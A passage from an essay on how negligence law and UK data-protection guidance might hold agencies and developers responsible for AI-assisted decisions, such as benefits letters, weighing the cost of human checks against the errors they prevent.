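General whistleblowing laws may not protect the officer enough. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but an officer who works more slowly has not reported anything. Her contract could state that she may refuse any letter she hasn't had time to check, and that refusals don't count against her quota. If managers still marked her down for refusing, she would at least have a written term to rely on.

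### How negligence law weighs the cost of checking

Courts may ask whether a check was worth its cost. Htin uses a formula that the American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, under which someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution and

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. An extra benefits officer costs £160 a day, or £3.33 for each of the 48 letters she can check, and a perfect check prevents an average loss of £4 (1% of £400). By this formula, the agency is negligent if it doesn't check every letter.

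The result changes easily. If the extra officers caught only 40% of mistakes, each check would prevent an average loss of £1.60, and the agency would not be negligent for skipping the checks. Nor would it be negligent if each check took 20 minutes and so cost £6.67. But if 6% of letters to self-employed claimants are wrong, checks that catch every mistake would prevent an average loss of £24 per letter, so the agency has little excuse for not checking them.

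Htin points out that the formula breaks down when the person can't do the check. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects tumours from patterns that no doctor can see, doctors can't verify its results. The burden of the precaution is effectively infinite, so arguably nobody is negligent. Htin would respond by giving duties to the organisation that uses the system and to its developer. The organisation would have to design the work around what people can do and train them for the system's failures. Courts would presume that the developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Both would have to keep monitoring the system and report serious failures.

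The infinite cost applies to only one precaution. The hospital could still test the tool on patients whose diagnoses later became clear, and the benefits agency could pay for 3,000 checks at £3.33 each. The total of £10,000 is 8p for each of the 125,000 letters the officer approves in a year. An agency that skipped such a cheap test would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps, though the officer could still argue that she had no power to do more.

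A weakness of Htin's presumption is that a developer could follow a risk management standard and document every step without measuring how many errors reviewers catch. A court could ask for that measurement directly. The formula also counts only the £400, although someone wrongly refused could lose their home. And it helps only people who can sue. In 1988 England's Court of Appeal held that an official who decided benefit claims owed claimants no duty of care in negligence, leaving them with the ordinary right of appeal.

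### Whether the standard would bar useful systems

The hospital's tumour tool would fail a standard that required somebody to check each output, even if the tool saved many lives. The same could be true of the benefits system. Suppose clerks working without AI get 3% of decisions wrong and the system gets 1% wrong. On 500 letters a day, the clerks would make fifteen errors and the system would make five. Banning the system because the officer couldn't find those five would leave claimants worse off.

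But the standard limits what the officer can promise, and the agency can often use the system without that promise. The ICO gives employers a similar choice. They can involve a person meaningfully in every decision, or treat the decisions as automated and apply safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and get a human to intervene. The agency could stop pretending that its officer checks 500 letters and have her review contested decisions and a random sample of letters instead. If 20 claimants a day asked for a review and each took ten minutes, she would still have time to check 28 random letters. The man who lost his housing support would probably gain more from a ten-minute review after his letter went out than from a 58-second check before. The random checks would still matter because many people who receive a wrong decision never complain.

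This reply is weaker when nobody can find out later whether a decision was right and the harm is permanent. Suppose a system recommended which children to take into care, for reasons that no social worker could assess. Reviews on request would come too late, and checking a sample of cases would show only how often social workers agreed with the system. It might make better decisions than they do, but nobody could honestly answer for that. In this case the standard would rule out a system that might be useful. That seems reasonable given how much harm a bad one could do.

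Small organisations might also be unable to meet the standard. A charity that sends 40 letters a month would take more than six years to send 3,000. It could pool its results with those of other charities that use the same version of the system for similar claims, or buy only from suppliers that let an independent tester publish the error rate.
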